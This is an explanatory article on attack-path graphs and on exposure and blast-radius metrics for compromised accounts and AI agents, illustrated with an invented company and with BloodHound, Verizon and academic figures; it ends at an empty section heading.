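# Exposure and blast-radius metrics: measuring how much a compromised account or AI agent can reach

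## What an attack-path graph records

An attack-path graph maps an organisation's accounts, machines and permissions to show what an intruder who has taken over one account or machine could take over next. A large company or government department has thousands of accounts, some belonging to people and many to software. Each account can open some files, run some programs or manage some of the other accounts. An intruder who steals an ordinary employee's password usually has to take over more accounts, one after another, to reach the systems that run everything else. Security teams use the graph to find those routes in advance. They also use it to calculate measures such as the share of accounts with a route to the most critical systems (exposure) and how much an intruder could reach with one stolen password (blast radius).

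Much of the early work on attack-path graphs concerned Active Directory, the Microsoft service in which most large companies keep their accounts and permissions. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, traces the idea to the 2009 Heat-ray study by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, which described an "identity snowball attack" in which each captured account helps to capture the next. In 2016 Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound, a program that draws these graphs from a company's directory data. SpecterOps, the company that develops BloodHound, has since extended it to cloud services, code repositories and, in July 2026, AI agents.

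### Principals, credentials and edges

A principal is anything that can hold permissions and act, such as a person's user account, a machine, a service account (one that a program uses unattended) or an AI agent. A credential is the password, key or token that a principal uses to prove its identity. A computer identifies the principal behind a login request by checking the credential, so anyone who holds the credential can act as that principal.

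Permissions are the rules on what each principal may do, such as read a folder or restart a server. Administrators usually grant them to groups rather than to individuals, and groups can contain other groups, so in a big organisation hardly anyone knows offhand who may do what.

Every principal and everything worth protecting is a node in the graph. An arrow, or edge, from x to y means that whoever controls x can take control of y or use it. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* gives the example of a company's service desk that is allowed to reset an employee's password without knowing the old one. An intruder who controls a service-desk account can reset Bob's password, log in as Bob and do whatever Bob may do, so the graph has an arrow from the service desk to Bob. Arrows always point in the direction of attack or privilege, as SpecterOps' *About BloodHound Edges* explains. A member of a group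 has an arrow to the group because the member has all of the group's privileges. A path is a chain of arrows, each starting where the last one ended.

An attack-path graph doesn't give every permission its own arrow that an attacker can follow. Active Directory, for example, has two permissions that are useless to an intruder separately but together allow an attack called DCSync. BloodHound looks for principals that hold both and draws a single arrow, which the *BloodHound Glossary* calls a composite edge, for the pair.

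That repair works for combinations someone has anticipated, but a general problem remains. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) explains that following arrows through an ordinary graph cannot distinguish a step that needs several things at once from a step that needs any one of them. If an account requires both a password and a hardware key, an arrow from the password to the account overstates what a password thief can do. Without the arrow, the graph misses a thief who has stolen both. The paper uses a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several nodes together. Most metrics in common use run on ordinary graphs.

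### Access graphs and attack-path graphs

Auditors have long used access graphs, which look similar to attack graphs. An access graph shows who may use what: users belong to groups, groups hold roles, and roles give access to resources. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) contrasts this with an attack graph, which shows what an attacker who controls one thing can reach from it.

Suppose a technician administers a laptop, and the payroll manager is logged in to it. In the access graph the technician has an arrow to the laptop, the payroll manager has an arrow to the payroll system, and nothing joins the two. Both permissions are sensible and an auditor would pass them. But when somebody logs in to a Windows machine, the login can leave material in the machine's memory that proves who they are, sometimes the password itself, and an administrator of the machine can get at it.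 Whoever controls the technician's account can therefore control the laptop, act as the payroll manager from there, and open payroll. The attack-path graph has an arrow from the laptop to the payroll manager. It looks backwards, since people use laptops and not the other way about, but it completes a path of three arrows:

technician → laptop → payroll manager → payroll

Nobody ever gave the technician anything to do with payroll.

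The middle arrow stands for an opportunity. SpecterOps notes in its documentation that a login session may leave usable credentials in memory, with exceptions for certain kinds of remote login. The arrow is also temporary, because sign-ins constantly change the graph. Ngo stresses that a map may be wrong within hours of being drawn.

SpecterOps sells software for drawing attack-path graphs, so it has a commercial interest in criticising access reviews, but its examples are still useful. It describes organisations in which every ordinary user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users never used these rights, but an intruder with one of their accounts used them within moments.

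An arrow can exist where no administrator has granted a permission. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in VMware's ESXi, software that lets one physical server host many virtual ones. If a company had connected ESXi to Active Directory, ESXi gave full administrative rights to any group named "ESX Admins", no matter who had created it. An account that could create groups therefore had a route to the servers that no list of permissions on those servers would have shown.

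### Tier zero

Tier 0 is the set of accounts and systems that let whoever controls them control the whole environment. A typical member is an identity administrator, who can create accounts, reset passwords and grant permissions, and so can act as any user. The name comes from a Microsoft scheme that sorts principals into levels. In Ngo's summary, tier 0 holds the administrators and servers that control the directory, tier 1 the business applications and those who run them, and tier 2 the ordinary users and their workstations. Arrows may run from a more privileged tier to a less privileged one but never the other way. An identity administrator who logs in to an ordinary laptop breaks this rule, because the login creates an arrow from the laptop to the administrator. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* renames tier 0 the "control plane", widens it to cover cloud identity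 systems and network controls, and counts AI agents among the users of the systems it protects.

The boundary of tier zero is partly a matter of choice. Microsoft's original definition included everything with "direct or indirect administrative control" of the directory. SpecterOps, in *What is Tier Zero* (2023), considers that wording muddled and proposes "a set of assets in control of enterprise identities and their security dependencies". A system's security dependency is anything whose security the system relies on, such as the hardware it runs on. In SpecterOps' account, if x controls y and y controls z, then x controls z.

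Taken literally, either definition would put every account with a path to tier zero inside tier zero, leaving no paths from outside to count. So SpecterOps also asks whether an organisation means a principal to have that much control, and whether the identity system could run without it. BloodHound Enterprise, the paid version of the program, starts from a standard list of the most powerful accounts and groups. It adds the members of those groups and the objects that structurally govern them, and SpecterOps advises customers to add further systems by hand. The program treats any control over tier zero from outside the resulting set as an attack path.

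Sensitive resources are data or systems, in any tier, that the organisation has marked as harmful to lose, leak or alter. A payroll database, for example, is outside tier zero because it gives nobody control of the directory, but its loss could be a disaster.

### Reachable authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a principal may do, from authority, which is what it can bring about. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. A mailing-list exchange between Karp and Miller (2026) includes an example closer to office work. A user has permission to call a service, which updates a database in response, so the user has the authority to make that update.

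A principal's reachable authority is everything it can come to control or use by following edges in the graph. The technician's reachable authority includes payroll, even though the technician's direct permissions cover only one laptop.

The graph records how permissions are arranged but not how the principals behave, so a path to the file doesn't prove that Bob can read it, because he needs Alice to cooperate. Miller and Shapiro conclude that a cautious calculation can return a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If an intruder has stolen a credential, "maybe" is often close to "yes", since a thief with Alice's password controls what her account does. "Maybe" is much weaker evidence if the intruder can only send requests to a service, because the service's code may refuse them. The "no" is only as reliable as the graph, since a missing arrow can hide a real path.

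### Searching forwards and backwards

The standard way to find everything reachable from a node is breadth-first search. The search begins with a queue containing only the starting node. It takes the node at the front, follows every arrow that leaves it, and adds each node it hasn't seen before to the back, repeating until the queue is empty. It finds nodes in order of their distance from the start, so it also gives the smallest number of steps to each. It never queues a node twice, so it can't loop forever, and it follows each arrow at most once. That matters for speed because corporate directories commonly have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of arrows, according to Ngo. Starting from the technician, the search finds the laptop, then the payroll manager, then payroll. Following the arrows backward from a node finds everything that can reach it. Starting from payroll, the backward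 search finds the payroll manager, the laptop and the technician. One backward search is enough to find every account with a path to a chosen target, however many accounts there are.

### An example graph

An invented company small enough to check by hand has eleven principals and five resources. Ten of the principals are ordinary:

- U1 to U5 are employees, and H is a clerk in human resources.
- A is a support agent, an AI system that answers employees' requests. M is the developer who made it.
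- B is a build agent, the software that turns source code into finished programs. Whether it is a fixed script or an AI model makes no difference to its arrows.
- D is the deployment account, under which finished programs go onto the company's servers.

The eleventh account, T, is an identity administrator and the only one in tier zero. The resources are support tickets (R1), source code (R2), the customer database (R3), backups (R4) and payroll (R5). Twenty arrows connect the accounts and resources.

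| Edge | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| U1, U2, U3, U4, U5 → A | Each of the five employees may invoke the support agent |
| A → M | The support agent acts with the credentials of its maker |
| M → B | The developer writes the instructions that the build agent carries out |
| M → D | The developer holds a key to the deployment account |
| B → D | The build agent uses the deployment account to install what it has built |
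| D → T | The deployment account can run software on the server where the identity administrator works |
| A → R1 | The support agent reads and updates tickets |
| M → R2 | The developer edits the source code |
| D → R3 | The deployment account can change the customer database |
| D → R4 | The deployment account can read and overwrite the backups |
| H → R5 | The clerk runs payroll |
| T → R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 | The identity administrator can obtain access to every resource |

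The arrow from A to M represents a standard option in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. A maker can connect an agent to another service with the maker's own credentials, which the agent then uses no matter who is asking. Microsoft allows this by default, but an administrator can turn it off. In the path that Shamir (2026) describes in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, an employee is allowed to use an agent, the agent acts as its maker, and the maker has access to sensitive cloud resources. Each setting is reasonable on its own, but together they let the employee reach those resources through the agent, regardless of the employee's own permissions. Shamir calls the switch from one principal's authority to another's an identity transition. BloodHound draws the arrow for it only after confirming that the agent does not use the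 caller's own identity.

The example is less careful. Its two arrows assume the worst case, in which anyone who can invoke A can make it do whatever M could do. This errs towards overstating the intruder's reach, because an employee who can only invoke A has less power over it than a co-author who can edit its instructions, as Shamir also points out. A might also hold M's credentials for only one service.

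Real systems also have routes from developer to deployment. Many companies keep their code on GitHub, which can also run build jobs. SpecterOps' *Repository can assume this cloud identity via OIDC federation* documents an arrow from a code repository to a cloud account, which means that someone who can run build jobs in the repository can obtain a token that the cloud provider accepts. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes an attack from a Google Cloud threat report in which attackers who controlled one GitHub account found a service account's token among the stored secrets. They used it to take over a role in the victim's Amazon cloud and reach the production systems.

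The graph includes D → T because software that installs programs on other machines can usually take those machines over. SpecterOps advises counting any system that can run code on tier-zero machines as tier zero itself, which would put D inside the boundary. The example company has drawn its boundary around T alone, as a company might if it had never thought of its deployment account as an administrator. The example also simplifies T, whose arrows lead only to resources. A real identity administrator could reset everybody's password and so would have arrows to all the other principals.

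Someone defending this company would want to know who can reach T, what A can reach, how many steps it takes, and which places the paths pass through.

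## Exposure: the share of accounts that can reach a critical asset

Exposure measures how many principals can reach a critical asset, and one backward search from the asset can count them. SpecterOps defines two versions in its documentation for BloodHound Enterprise. The exposure count is the number of principals with an attack path of any length to a privileged asset. The exposure percentage is that count as a share of all principals in the environment, such as an Active Directory domain (a single directory of accounts and machines).

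The asset sits in a zone, a group of objects that the organisation protects at the same level. Tier zero is the highest zone. The calculation includes only principals outside the asset's zone and any zone ranked above it, since those inside already hold the privileges in question. A principal counts equally whether it reaches the asset directly or through intermediaries. For example, someone who can reset the password of a colleague who can reset an administrator's password counts as much as the colleague.

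Let N be the set of principals outside the chosen zone and all higher zones, and let E be the subset of N with at least one path into the chosen zone. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of its members.

exposure count = |E|

exposure percentage = 100 × |E| ÷ |N|

In the example company, the zone is tier zero, which contains only T. A backward search from T finds D, then M and B, then A, then the five employees. It doesn't find H, the clerk, because H's only arrow leads to payroll. Nine of the ten ordinary accounts have a path to T, so exposure is 90%. If "principals in an environment" also includes T, the denominator is eleven and exposure is 82%. The difference is negligible in a directory with a few dozen administrators and tens of thousands of other accounts.

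In the sponsored article *From Access to Attack Paths*, SpecterOps' chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson (2025), uses the word more loosely to describe how easily an attacker can reach a given identity, and says exposure reflects "the number, type, and length of attack paths" leading there. This is closer to what a defender wants to know. A company where every employee is one easy step from T is surely worse off than one where they all need four difficult ones, yet both could have an exposure of 90% under the documented definition. But Atkinson gives no rule for combining number, type and length, so two analysts could score the same graph differently. The documented percentage is cruder, but anyone who has the graph and knows the boundary can check it.

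### How one account's problem spreads

A misconfiguration that gives one employee too much power may be a serious problem. *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management* (Kohler, 2022) illustrates this with an invented help-desk worker called Riley. Riley created a server and still has owner's rights over it when somebody promotes it to a domain controller, a machine that runs Active Directory. Riley now has a direct path into tier zero, but a list of misconfigurations would show only one user with one excessive right.

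Kohler, SpecterOps' chief product officer, then asks who can take over Riley's account. Everyone else on the help desk and the system administrators can change Riley's password. Riley has also just installed software on every workstation in the company, using a script that logged in to each one with Riley's credentials. Those logins may have left usable credentials behind, as the payroll manager's login did on the technician's laptop. Anyone who controls a workstation may therefore be able to act as Riley and take over the domain controller, so most of the company now has a path to tier zero.

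Exposure depends on the script as much as on the server. Before Riley ran the script, the exposed group was the help desk, the system administrators and anyone who could reach them. Afterwards it included most of the organisation, although no administrator had changed a permission. Exposure can rise this sharply overnight and fall again when the sessions end.

In the example graph, D is in Riley's position. It is the only account with an arrow straight into T, so a review of direct permissions would find one account in ten. Searching backward from D adds the other eight. BloodHound Enterprise runs this search for each opening into a zone and grades the opening by the share of accounts that can reach it. SpecterOps rates 95% and above as critical, 80% to 94% as high, 40% to 79% as moderate, and anything lower as low. D → T would rate as high. In favor of this method, Kohler argues that a fixed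 rating for each type of misconfiguration would not reflect who can reach Riley, which varies by company.

### Figures from real organisations

On average, more than 70% of users in an Active Directory domain have a path to tier zero, according to a SpecterOps datasheet (2025). SpecterOps has published much the same figure several times, including in Atkinson's sponsored article in Cyber Defense Magazine, *The Risk of Identity Attack Paths*. Atkinson adds that an average domain or cloud directory holds 130,000 identities and resources, with 3.5 million abusable relationships between them. The article also reports that every BloodHound Enterprise deployment so far had at least one unprivileged identity with a path to critical resources.

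SpecterOps discloses very little about where this number comes from. The organisations appear to be its own customers. Kohler (2021) writes in *Active Directory Attack Paths* that the early customers ranged from small organisations with a single domain to members of the Fortune 50. Neither of Atkinson's articles gives the number of organisations, the dates of the measurements or the method of averaging. Companies that buy attack-path software may have messier directories than other companies, or tidier ones because their security teams are better funded.

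SpecterOps reports that customers often cut their tier-zero exposure by over 30% in the first 30 days, so an average taken from first scans would be higher than an average across customers who have used the product for a year. The target also differs between versions of the figure. In the sponsored article, the 70% have a path to "a high-value target", which may be a business-critical system outside tier zero. Including more systems as targets can only increase the number of accounts that can reach one. The figure also covers only users, whereas the software's own percentage includes computers.

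Even a sound average would not show how much exposure varies between companies. An average of 70% could mean that every company is near 70%, or that seven in ten are near 100% and the rest are close to zero, with no company near the average.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of incidents and other security data from almost a hundred contributors, examined attack graphs collected from organisations and reported that 16% of the organisations had about 80% exposure. The figure appears in a chapter on how intruders get from an ordinary account to an administrator's, "The paths of privilege escalation". Verizon also reviewed the published countermeasures for the known techniques and found that managing privileges would help against about 65% of them, while installing software patches would help against only about 10%.

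Verizon explains its exposure figure as a chance, not as a share of accounts. It says an intruder with low-level privileges had "an 80% or better chance" of compromising a key administrative account or piece of infrastructure. It doesn't give the number of organisations behind the figure or exposure values for the other 84% of them. A chart of the ten most common attack paths has a sample size of 1,500, but Verizon doesn't connect that number to the exposure result.

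The underlying number is probably a share of accounts. The chapter uses SpecterOps' vocabulary, including "Tier Zero", and Verizon lists the company (as "Spectre Ops") among its contributors. In SpecterOps' usage, 80% exposure would mean that 80% of principals have a path. But Verizon doesn't identify who supplied the graphs, so this is an inference.

It is also unclear whether the 16% are organisations at "about 80%" or at "80% or better". If they are all the organisations at 80% or above, and SpecterOps' average of 70% held for the whole sample, the remaining organisations would have to average roughly 64% to 68%, and high exposure would be normal. If they are only the organisations close to 80%, the figure doesn't show how many others are at 100%.

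### A share of accounts is not a chance of success

In *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in*, Jason Fruge (2026), who works for the attack-path software company XM Cyber, repeats Verizon's interpretation of the 80% as an attacker's odds of reaching a key administrative account. Atkinson interprets SpecterOps' average the same way, giving an intruder who phishes a random user a seven in ten chance of taking over the enterprise.

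The share of accounts that can reach a critical asset equals an intruder's chance of reaching it only under generous assumptions. The intruder's first account must be drawn at random from all the accounts counted, every arrow on the path must work when the intruder tries it, and nobody must notice and intervene. Atkinson's "random user" accounts for the random draw, but the other two assumptions are still needed.

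Real intruders don't pick accounts at random. Some try passwords leaked from other websites, so they get the accounts of people who reuse passwords. Verizon found that in the median organisation, 4% of scanned accounts had a password that had already appeared in a breach. If the only such account in the example company belongs to H, an intruder who relies on leaked passwords has no path to T. If it belongs to U3, the intruder has a path but may fail along the way. The shortest path has four steps. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the intruder would reach T by that path about two times in three.

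In an appendix on using the data in Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that treating a statistic as a probability is a common mistake. For example, ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches in the report, but that doesn't give any particular company a 48% chance of being hit. Similarly, an exposure of 80% means that the graph contains a route to a critical asset from 80% of the accounts, which is serious but shouldn't be read as a probability.

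### Changes that move the number

The percentage is also an unreliable guide to whether a company has become safer. The table shows six changes to the example, each made separately to the original graph.

| Change | Accounts outside the zone | Accounts with a path into it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Add 90 dormant accounts with no arrows | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Add 90 dormant accounts that may invoke A | 100 | 99 | 99% |
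| Move D into tier zero | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Add payroll to the protected zone | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Remove M → D | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Remove D → T | 10 | 0 | 0% |

If 90 former employees still have dormant accounts with no arrows, exposure falls from 90% to 9% and the grade for D → T falls from high to low, even though the same nine accounts can still take over T. A company that then deleted the dormant accounts would see its exposure rise tenfold. The exposure count stays at nine throughout, so it should always appear next to the percentage.

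Dormant accounts in a real directory may well have arrows, because some built-in groups contain every account. Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, a product guide from a security news outlet that SpecterOps sponsors, describes a typical first finding in which every account in the directory controlled a policy that applied to a tier-zero server, making each dormant account another way in. In the table's version, the 90 dormant accounts are allowed to invoke A, which brings exposure to 99%. They belong in the count because a thief can use a dormant account as well as an active one.

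So leaving out inactive accounts would be a poor fix. BloodHound Enterprise does count only enabled machines with a login in the past 14 days for a different measure, the share of computers it has scanned. But its graph of exposure over time widens the count to include principals in trusted or connected environments. A company that buys a competitor and links the two directories may therefore see its exposure change before anyone changes anything in tier zero.

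### Moving the boundary

Moving D into tier zero, as SpecterOps advises, lowers the example company's exposure count from nine to eight. No account loses any access, and the count falls only because D is no longer one of the accounts outside tier zero.

Nathan Davis, an account manager at SpecterOps, describes a similar case in *Getting Started with BHE* (2025). Davis starts with one tier-zero group, Domain Admins, and nine principals that can reach it, four of them with direct control. Davis then adds Group A, one of the nine, to tier zero. Although the company's permissions haven't changed, exposure falls to eight, while the number of findings (individual openings into the zone) doubles from four to eight because the software now also lists the five principals that can modify Group A.

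Davis has good reason to consider the second picture more accurate. The software's default list leaves out some systems that can control tier zero, such as password managers that can change its passwords and the account that synchronises the directory with Microsoft's cloud. Adding them shows defenders where tier zero's real boundary is and who can cross it.

If a principal already has a path into the zone, moving it inside lowers the count by exactly one, because the principal is no longer counted and everything that could reach it could already reach the zone. Adding an object that has no path into the zone may raise the count, because the accounts that can reach the object are now included. Payroll, for example, has no arrow to T, so adding it brings H into the count and raises exposure to 100%.

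At the extreme, a company could declare D, B, M, A and all five employees part of tier zero. Exposure would then be 0%, because only H would remain outside and H has no path in. No security team would do this deliberately, but any team under pressure to lower its exposure figure has an incentive to widen the boundary. BloodHound Enterprise plots the number of objects in the zone alongside exposure, so readers can see when the two changed together. Comparing companies is harder because each may have added its own systems to the default list. This also weakens any average across companies, including SpecterOps' 70%.

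### One path or a thousand

Each account counts once, however many paths it has. In the example, the developer can reach D directly or through the build agent, so each employee has two routes to T. Removing M → D eliminates one of them, but exposure stays at 90%. An administrator could spend months closing 999 of the 1,000 routes from a group of accounts without changing the exposure figure.

Counting this way is defensible because an intruder needs only one route, and an account with one open route can still lead to the loss of the whole environment. Giving partial credit for closing the other 999 could make a company feel safer than it is. But a single long route through a closely watched system does not pose the same danger as a thousand short ones, and Atkinson's looser definition allows for that difference. The choice depends on whether the metric is meant to show that a route exists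 or to estimate how hard it is to use.

### Zero exposure and Privilege Zones

Suppose D → T is removed, for instance by stopping the deployment account from running software on the identity administrator's server. No outside account then has a path to T, and exposure falls to 0%. An intruder who steals an employee's password can no longer take over the identity system by any route in the graph. According to Risky Business, SpecterOps reports that customers can reach 0% in practice, with no attack paths to any tier-zero asset.

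Two risks remain even if the graph has no missing edges. One is a flaw in T itself. SpecterOps gives no exposure figure for a vulnerability that lies in a single principal, since there is no path to count, so T could have an easily guessed password and exposure would still be 0%. The other concerns everything outside tier zero. The support agent can still get to the customer database and the backups through its maker and the deployment account:

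A → M → D → R3 and R4

All five employees can take the same route by invoking the agent. An attacker with any one of their passwords could damage the company's customer records and their backups, and the tier-zero dashboard would still show a perfect score.

SpecterOps accepts this criticism. In its 2025 report, it writes that hardly anyone beyond administrators and security professionals cares about tier zero for its own sake. Organisations care about regulated data, applications that bring in revenue, and equipment that must keep working during an attack, such as a hospital's MRI scanner. In response, SpecterOps announced Privilege Zones in 2025 as a premium option for BloodHound Enterprise. Customers can define zones by tier, sensitivity or business function, and the software looks for paths that cross into them. SpecterOps' glossary, which earlier defined exposure only for tier zero,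 now covers any privileged asset.

With D → T removed, the example company could draw a zone around the customer database and the backups, ranked below tier zero. The calculation excludes T because it belongs to a higher zone. Nine of the ten other accounts, all but H, can reach the new zone, so its exposure is 90%, while tier zero's is 0%. A separate zone around payroll would have an exposure of 10% because only H can reach it.

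H is supposed to run payroll, though, and D is supposed to change the customer database. The exposure count doesn't separate access that a job requires from access that nobody intended. To account for this, the company can put the legitimate account inside each zone. Payroll's exposure then falls to 0%. Exposure of the customer database and backups becomes eight out of nine, or 89%, and those eight include the support agent and five employees who have no legitimate reason to change either. But deciding who belongs inside is another judgement about boundaries, and the developer is a hard case because they were given the key to D on purpose.

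Ranking the zones can also hide attack paths. SpecterOps arranges zones in a strict hierarchy and leaves out principals in higher zones when calculating a zone's exposure. That suits tier zero, whose members can usually reach everything below, but payroll and customer data have no natural order. If the company ranked payroll higher and placed H in the payroll zone, the exposure figure for customer data would no longer count H. The figure would then stay the same even if a path from H to the customer database appeared later.

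Someone also has to identify each asset worth a zone, and each zone gets its own percentage. Those percentages don't show how much an intruder gains from any one account. A and U1 each add one account to the exposure of the customer database, and H adds one to the exposure of payroll when H is outside the payroll zone. But even with D → T removed, A's credential opens the support tickets, the source code, the customer database and the backups, while H's opens only payroll. Finding that difference requires a search forward from each account.

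## Blast radius: what one credential can reach

Blast radius measures how much an intruder can reach from one compromised starting point, such as a stolen credential. A forward search from that point finds the reachable nodes, which a security team can summarize as a count of sensitive resources or a weighted score.

For a starting node s, let Reach(s) be the set containing s and every node that a path from s leads to. For the example company's support agent:

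Reach(A) = {A, M, B, D, T, R1, R2, R3, R4, R5}

That is everything in the graph except H and the five employees. The set contains five resources, although A has direct permission for only one of them, the support tickets. The credentials of A's maker open the source code, the deployment account opens the customer database and the backups, and the identity administrator can open payroll.

A plain count treats the tickets as equal to the customer database. The company can instead give each resource v a weight w(v) for the harm an intruder could do with it. Suppose the weights are 1 for the tickets, 3 for the source code, 10 each for the customer database and the backups, and 5 for payroll. Accounts have a weight of zero, because they matter here only for what they open. The weighted score is:

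BR(s) = Σ w(v), summed over every v in Reach(s)

For A this is 1 + 3 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 29, the highest possible score.

Each resource counts once, however many routes lead to it. Adding up the separate scores of M, B, D and T would count the customer database four times. If an intruder has two credentials, the team should likewise merge the two sets of reachable resources before adding the weights.

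Removing D → T takes payroll out of A's reach and leaves four resources with a total weight of 24. Removing A → M leaves only the tickets, with a weight of 1. A's direct permissions are the same in all three cases, so an access review would show no difference.

With A → M removed, A and H each reach one resource, but A scores 1 and H scores 5. That ranking is only as good as the weights, which someone at the company has to choose. Adding the weights also treats losing two resources rated 5 as being as bad as losing one rated 10. That is reasonable if the weights are estimates in money, but there is no particular reason to expect it of ratings out of ten.

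In the original graph, ten of the eleven accounts score 29. An ordinary employee's password scores as high as the identity administrator's, although a thief who starts with the employee's has to get through at least four more accounts (A, M, D and T) to reach payroll. BR(s) is the worst case for credential s because it assumes that every arrow works. Removing D → T lowers the scores to 24 for A and the employees, 23 for M, and 20 for B and D, while H still scores 5.

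### Why BloodHound measures impact

BloodHound Enterprise originally rated attack paths by exposure alone. Version 6.3, released in December 2024, added a forward measure called impact. *Unwrapping BloodHound v6.3 with Impact Analysis* (Kohler, 2024) explains the change using Kerberoasting, an attack on service accounts in Active Directory. Any directory user can obtain data for guessing such an account's password offline, so the exposure is always 100%.

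A company might have dozens of these accounts, all with the same exposure because everyone can attack them. They differ only in what an intruder can do after guessing the password. One might run a printer queue, while another might control the whole directory. SpecterOps's new algorithm, "Butterfly", therefore measures both who can reach each weakness and what an intruder can reach from it. It also rates each finding separately, whereas earlier versions gave one rating to each type of attack path.

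SpecterOps defines the impact count as the number of principals an intruder could compromise through an attack path, and the impact percentage as the share of the environment affected. A weakness in a single principal has no exposure figure but still gets an impact figure. SpecterOps advises customers to consider exposure and impact together and usually to start with findings that are high on both. This advice doesn't settle the harder choice between a weakness that everyone can exploit for little gain and one that few can exploit for a great deal.

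Impact counts principals, not data. If the example company removes D → T, the deployment account can no longer take over any other account. Its impact count, excluding D itself, is then zero, but D can still reach the customer database and the backups, which have a combined weight of 20. In a real company the database would run on a server, which BloodHound may count as a principal. That server would add only one to the count, the same as a lobby computer that shows visitors a map.

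### How likely each credential is to be stolen

The worst case for a credential doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to steal it. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, bring the likelihood in by multiplying each starting point's reach by its probability of compromise:

expected blast radius = Σ p(s) × BR(s), summed over every starting point s

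Here p(s) is the chance that an intruder compromises s within a fixed period, such as the time between password changes. Suppose the example company estimates p(s) at 5% for each employee, 0.1% for the well-guarded identity administrator and 1% for every other account. These probabilities are invented to show how the measures can give different results.

| Change | Exposure of tier zero | BR(A) | Highest BR outside tier zero | Expected blast radius |
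|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 29 | 29 | 8.5 |
| Remove D → T | 0% | 24 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Remove A → M | 30% | 1 | 29 | 1.2 |
| Remove both | 0% | 1 | 23 | 1.0 |

A team choosing one change by exposure alone would remove D → T. That brings exposure to zero but cuts the expected blast radius by less than a fifth, because the employees can still reach the customer database and the backups. Removing A → M cuts the expected blast radius by 86%, but the developer, the build agent and the deployment account can still reach everything. I would make both changes. A company that could make only one would have to decide whether it worried more about a common theft or a rare one.

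The formula also shows why accounts that intruders often compromise should have little beneath them. Suppose one of two services must issue the other's credential, so an intruder who compromises the issuer gets both. The billing service has a 1% chance of compromise and a weight of 10, and the public chat service has a 20% chance and a weight of 1. Having billing issue chat's credential adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the expected blast radius, while having chat issue billing's adds 0.2 × 10 = 2, or 200 times as much. For a longer chain, in which each service issues the next one's credential, Taipale and Lainio prove that the best order ranks services by the ratio of probability to weight, with the lowest at the top.

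The score is an upper limit on the expected loss, because it counts a resource twice if an intruder compromises two accounts above it. The overcount is small when the probabilities of compromise are small. In one of the paper's examples, two services each have a 90% chance of compromise and a third has a 1% chance, all with a weight of 1. Putting one risky service above the other scores 2.71, and putting the safe service above a risky one scores 1.82. If the compromises are independent and each service counts only once, the expected losses are 1.90 and 1.81. The safer design therefore reduces the expected loss by only about 0.09, compared with a 0.89 reduction in the score.

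### Testing the expected score

Taipale and Lainio, who work at the Finnish financial group OP Pohjola, built the score for services that obtain credentials from a central issuer or from one another. A thief who compromises the issuer can reach every service below it. Splitting the services into groups with separate issuers limits that damage, but calls between groups take longer because the services must authenticate each other again. Their method looks for the grouping and credential chains that give the lowest expected blast radius within a limit on delay.

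They first tested it on invented systems of nine services in three groups, small enough for a computer to check every grouping. They compared choosing the groups and the credential chains together with choosing the groups first, which treated each issuer as if it supplied every service directly. Choosing them together gave a lower score in 195 of 230 comparisons. It could never give a higher score because it checked every grouping, so the size of the gain is more informative than how often it scored lower. Where each service obtained its credential from the one before, choosing the groups first produced scores about 30% higher on average. With only two levels of services, the difference was under 3%.

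They also used recorded traffic from Train-Ticket, a system of 32 services. On a fast local network, their method cut the expected loss by 31% under one delay limit and 36% under another, compared with keeping all the services in one group. Choosing groups only to minimise delay cut the expected loss by 12%. On a slower network that lost some data, the method's results overlapped with those from grouping services that call each other often.

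The replay used real traffic but assumed probabilities and weights, so the 36% doesn't measure a reduction in actual losses. It also assumed that no issuer could be compromised. Giving every issuer the same nonzero chance of compromise would add the same amount to each design's score, which would shrink the percentage saved without changing the designs' order.

### What an average can hide

In *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) define a "Blast-Radius Estimate" as the share of a network that an intruder starting on a random machine should expect to take over within a set number of steps. Their graph connects machines through network services such as remote login. For every pair of machines, they calculate the probability that an intruder who starts on one takes over the other within that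 number of steps. The estimate is the mean of these probabilities over all pairs, including each machine paired with itself.

Two networks of 100 machines can both have an estimate of about 2% but very different worst cases. In the first, 99 machines give access to no others, and the last holds an administrator's credential that opens all the others. Counting each machine as reaching itself, 99 + 100 = 199 of the 10,000 pairs end in a takeover. In the second, each machine can take over exactly one partner, which makes 200 pairs. The worst theft compromises all 100 machines in the first network and two in the second.

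The paper's example has three machines and an estimate of 70%. Calculated separately, the figures are 33% for an intruder who starts on the database, 77% for one who starts on the web server and 100% for one who starts on the application server. The model also treats the first step as certain to succeed and applies probabilities only to later steps, which raises the estimate. Tyagi and Murugesan break this rule in a second example, multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 to get a 2% chance of reaching a database in two steps, whereas their formula would give 20%.

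Weighting by probability doesn't remove the problem. In the example company, the identity administrator's credential opens everything but contributes only 0.029 of the expected 8.5, because a theft is so unlikely. Taipale and Lainio include a worst-case figure among their supplementary measures:

BR_max = the largest BR(s) of any starting point s

In the worked example of six equally weighted services, the expected blast radius falls from 0.06 to 0.03 when credentials are issued directly. BR_max stays at 3 because each issuer still controls three services. Reporting both numbers and naming the credential behind the maximum would keep a low average from hiding a credential that opens every service.

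### The database and its backups

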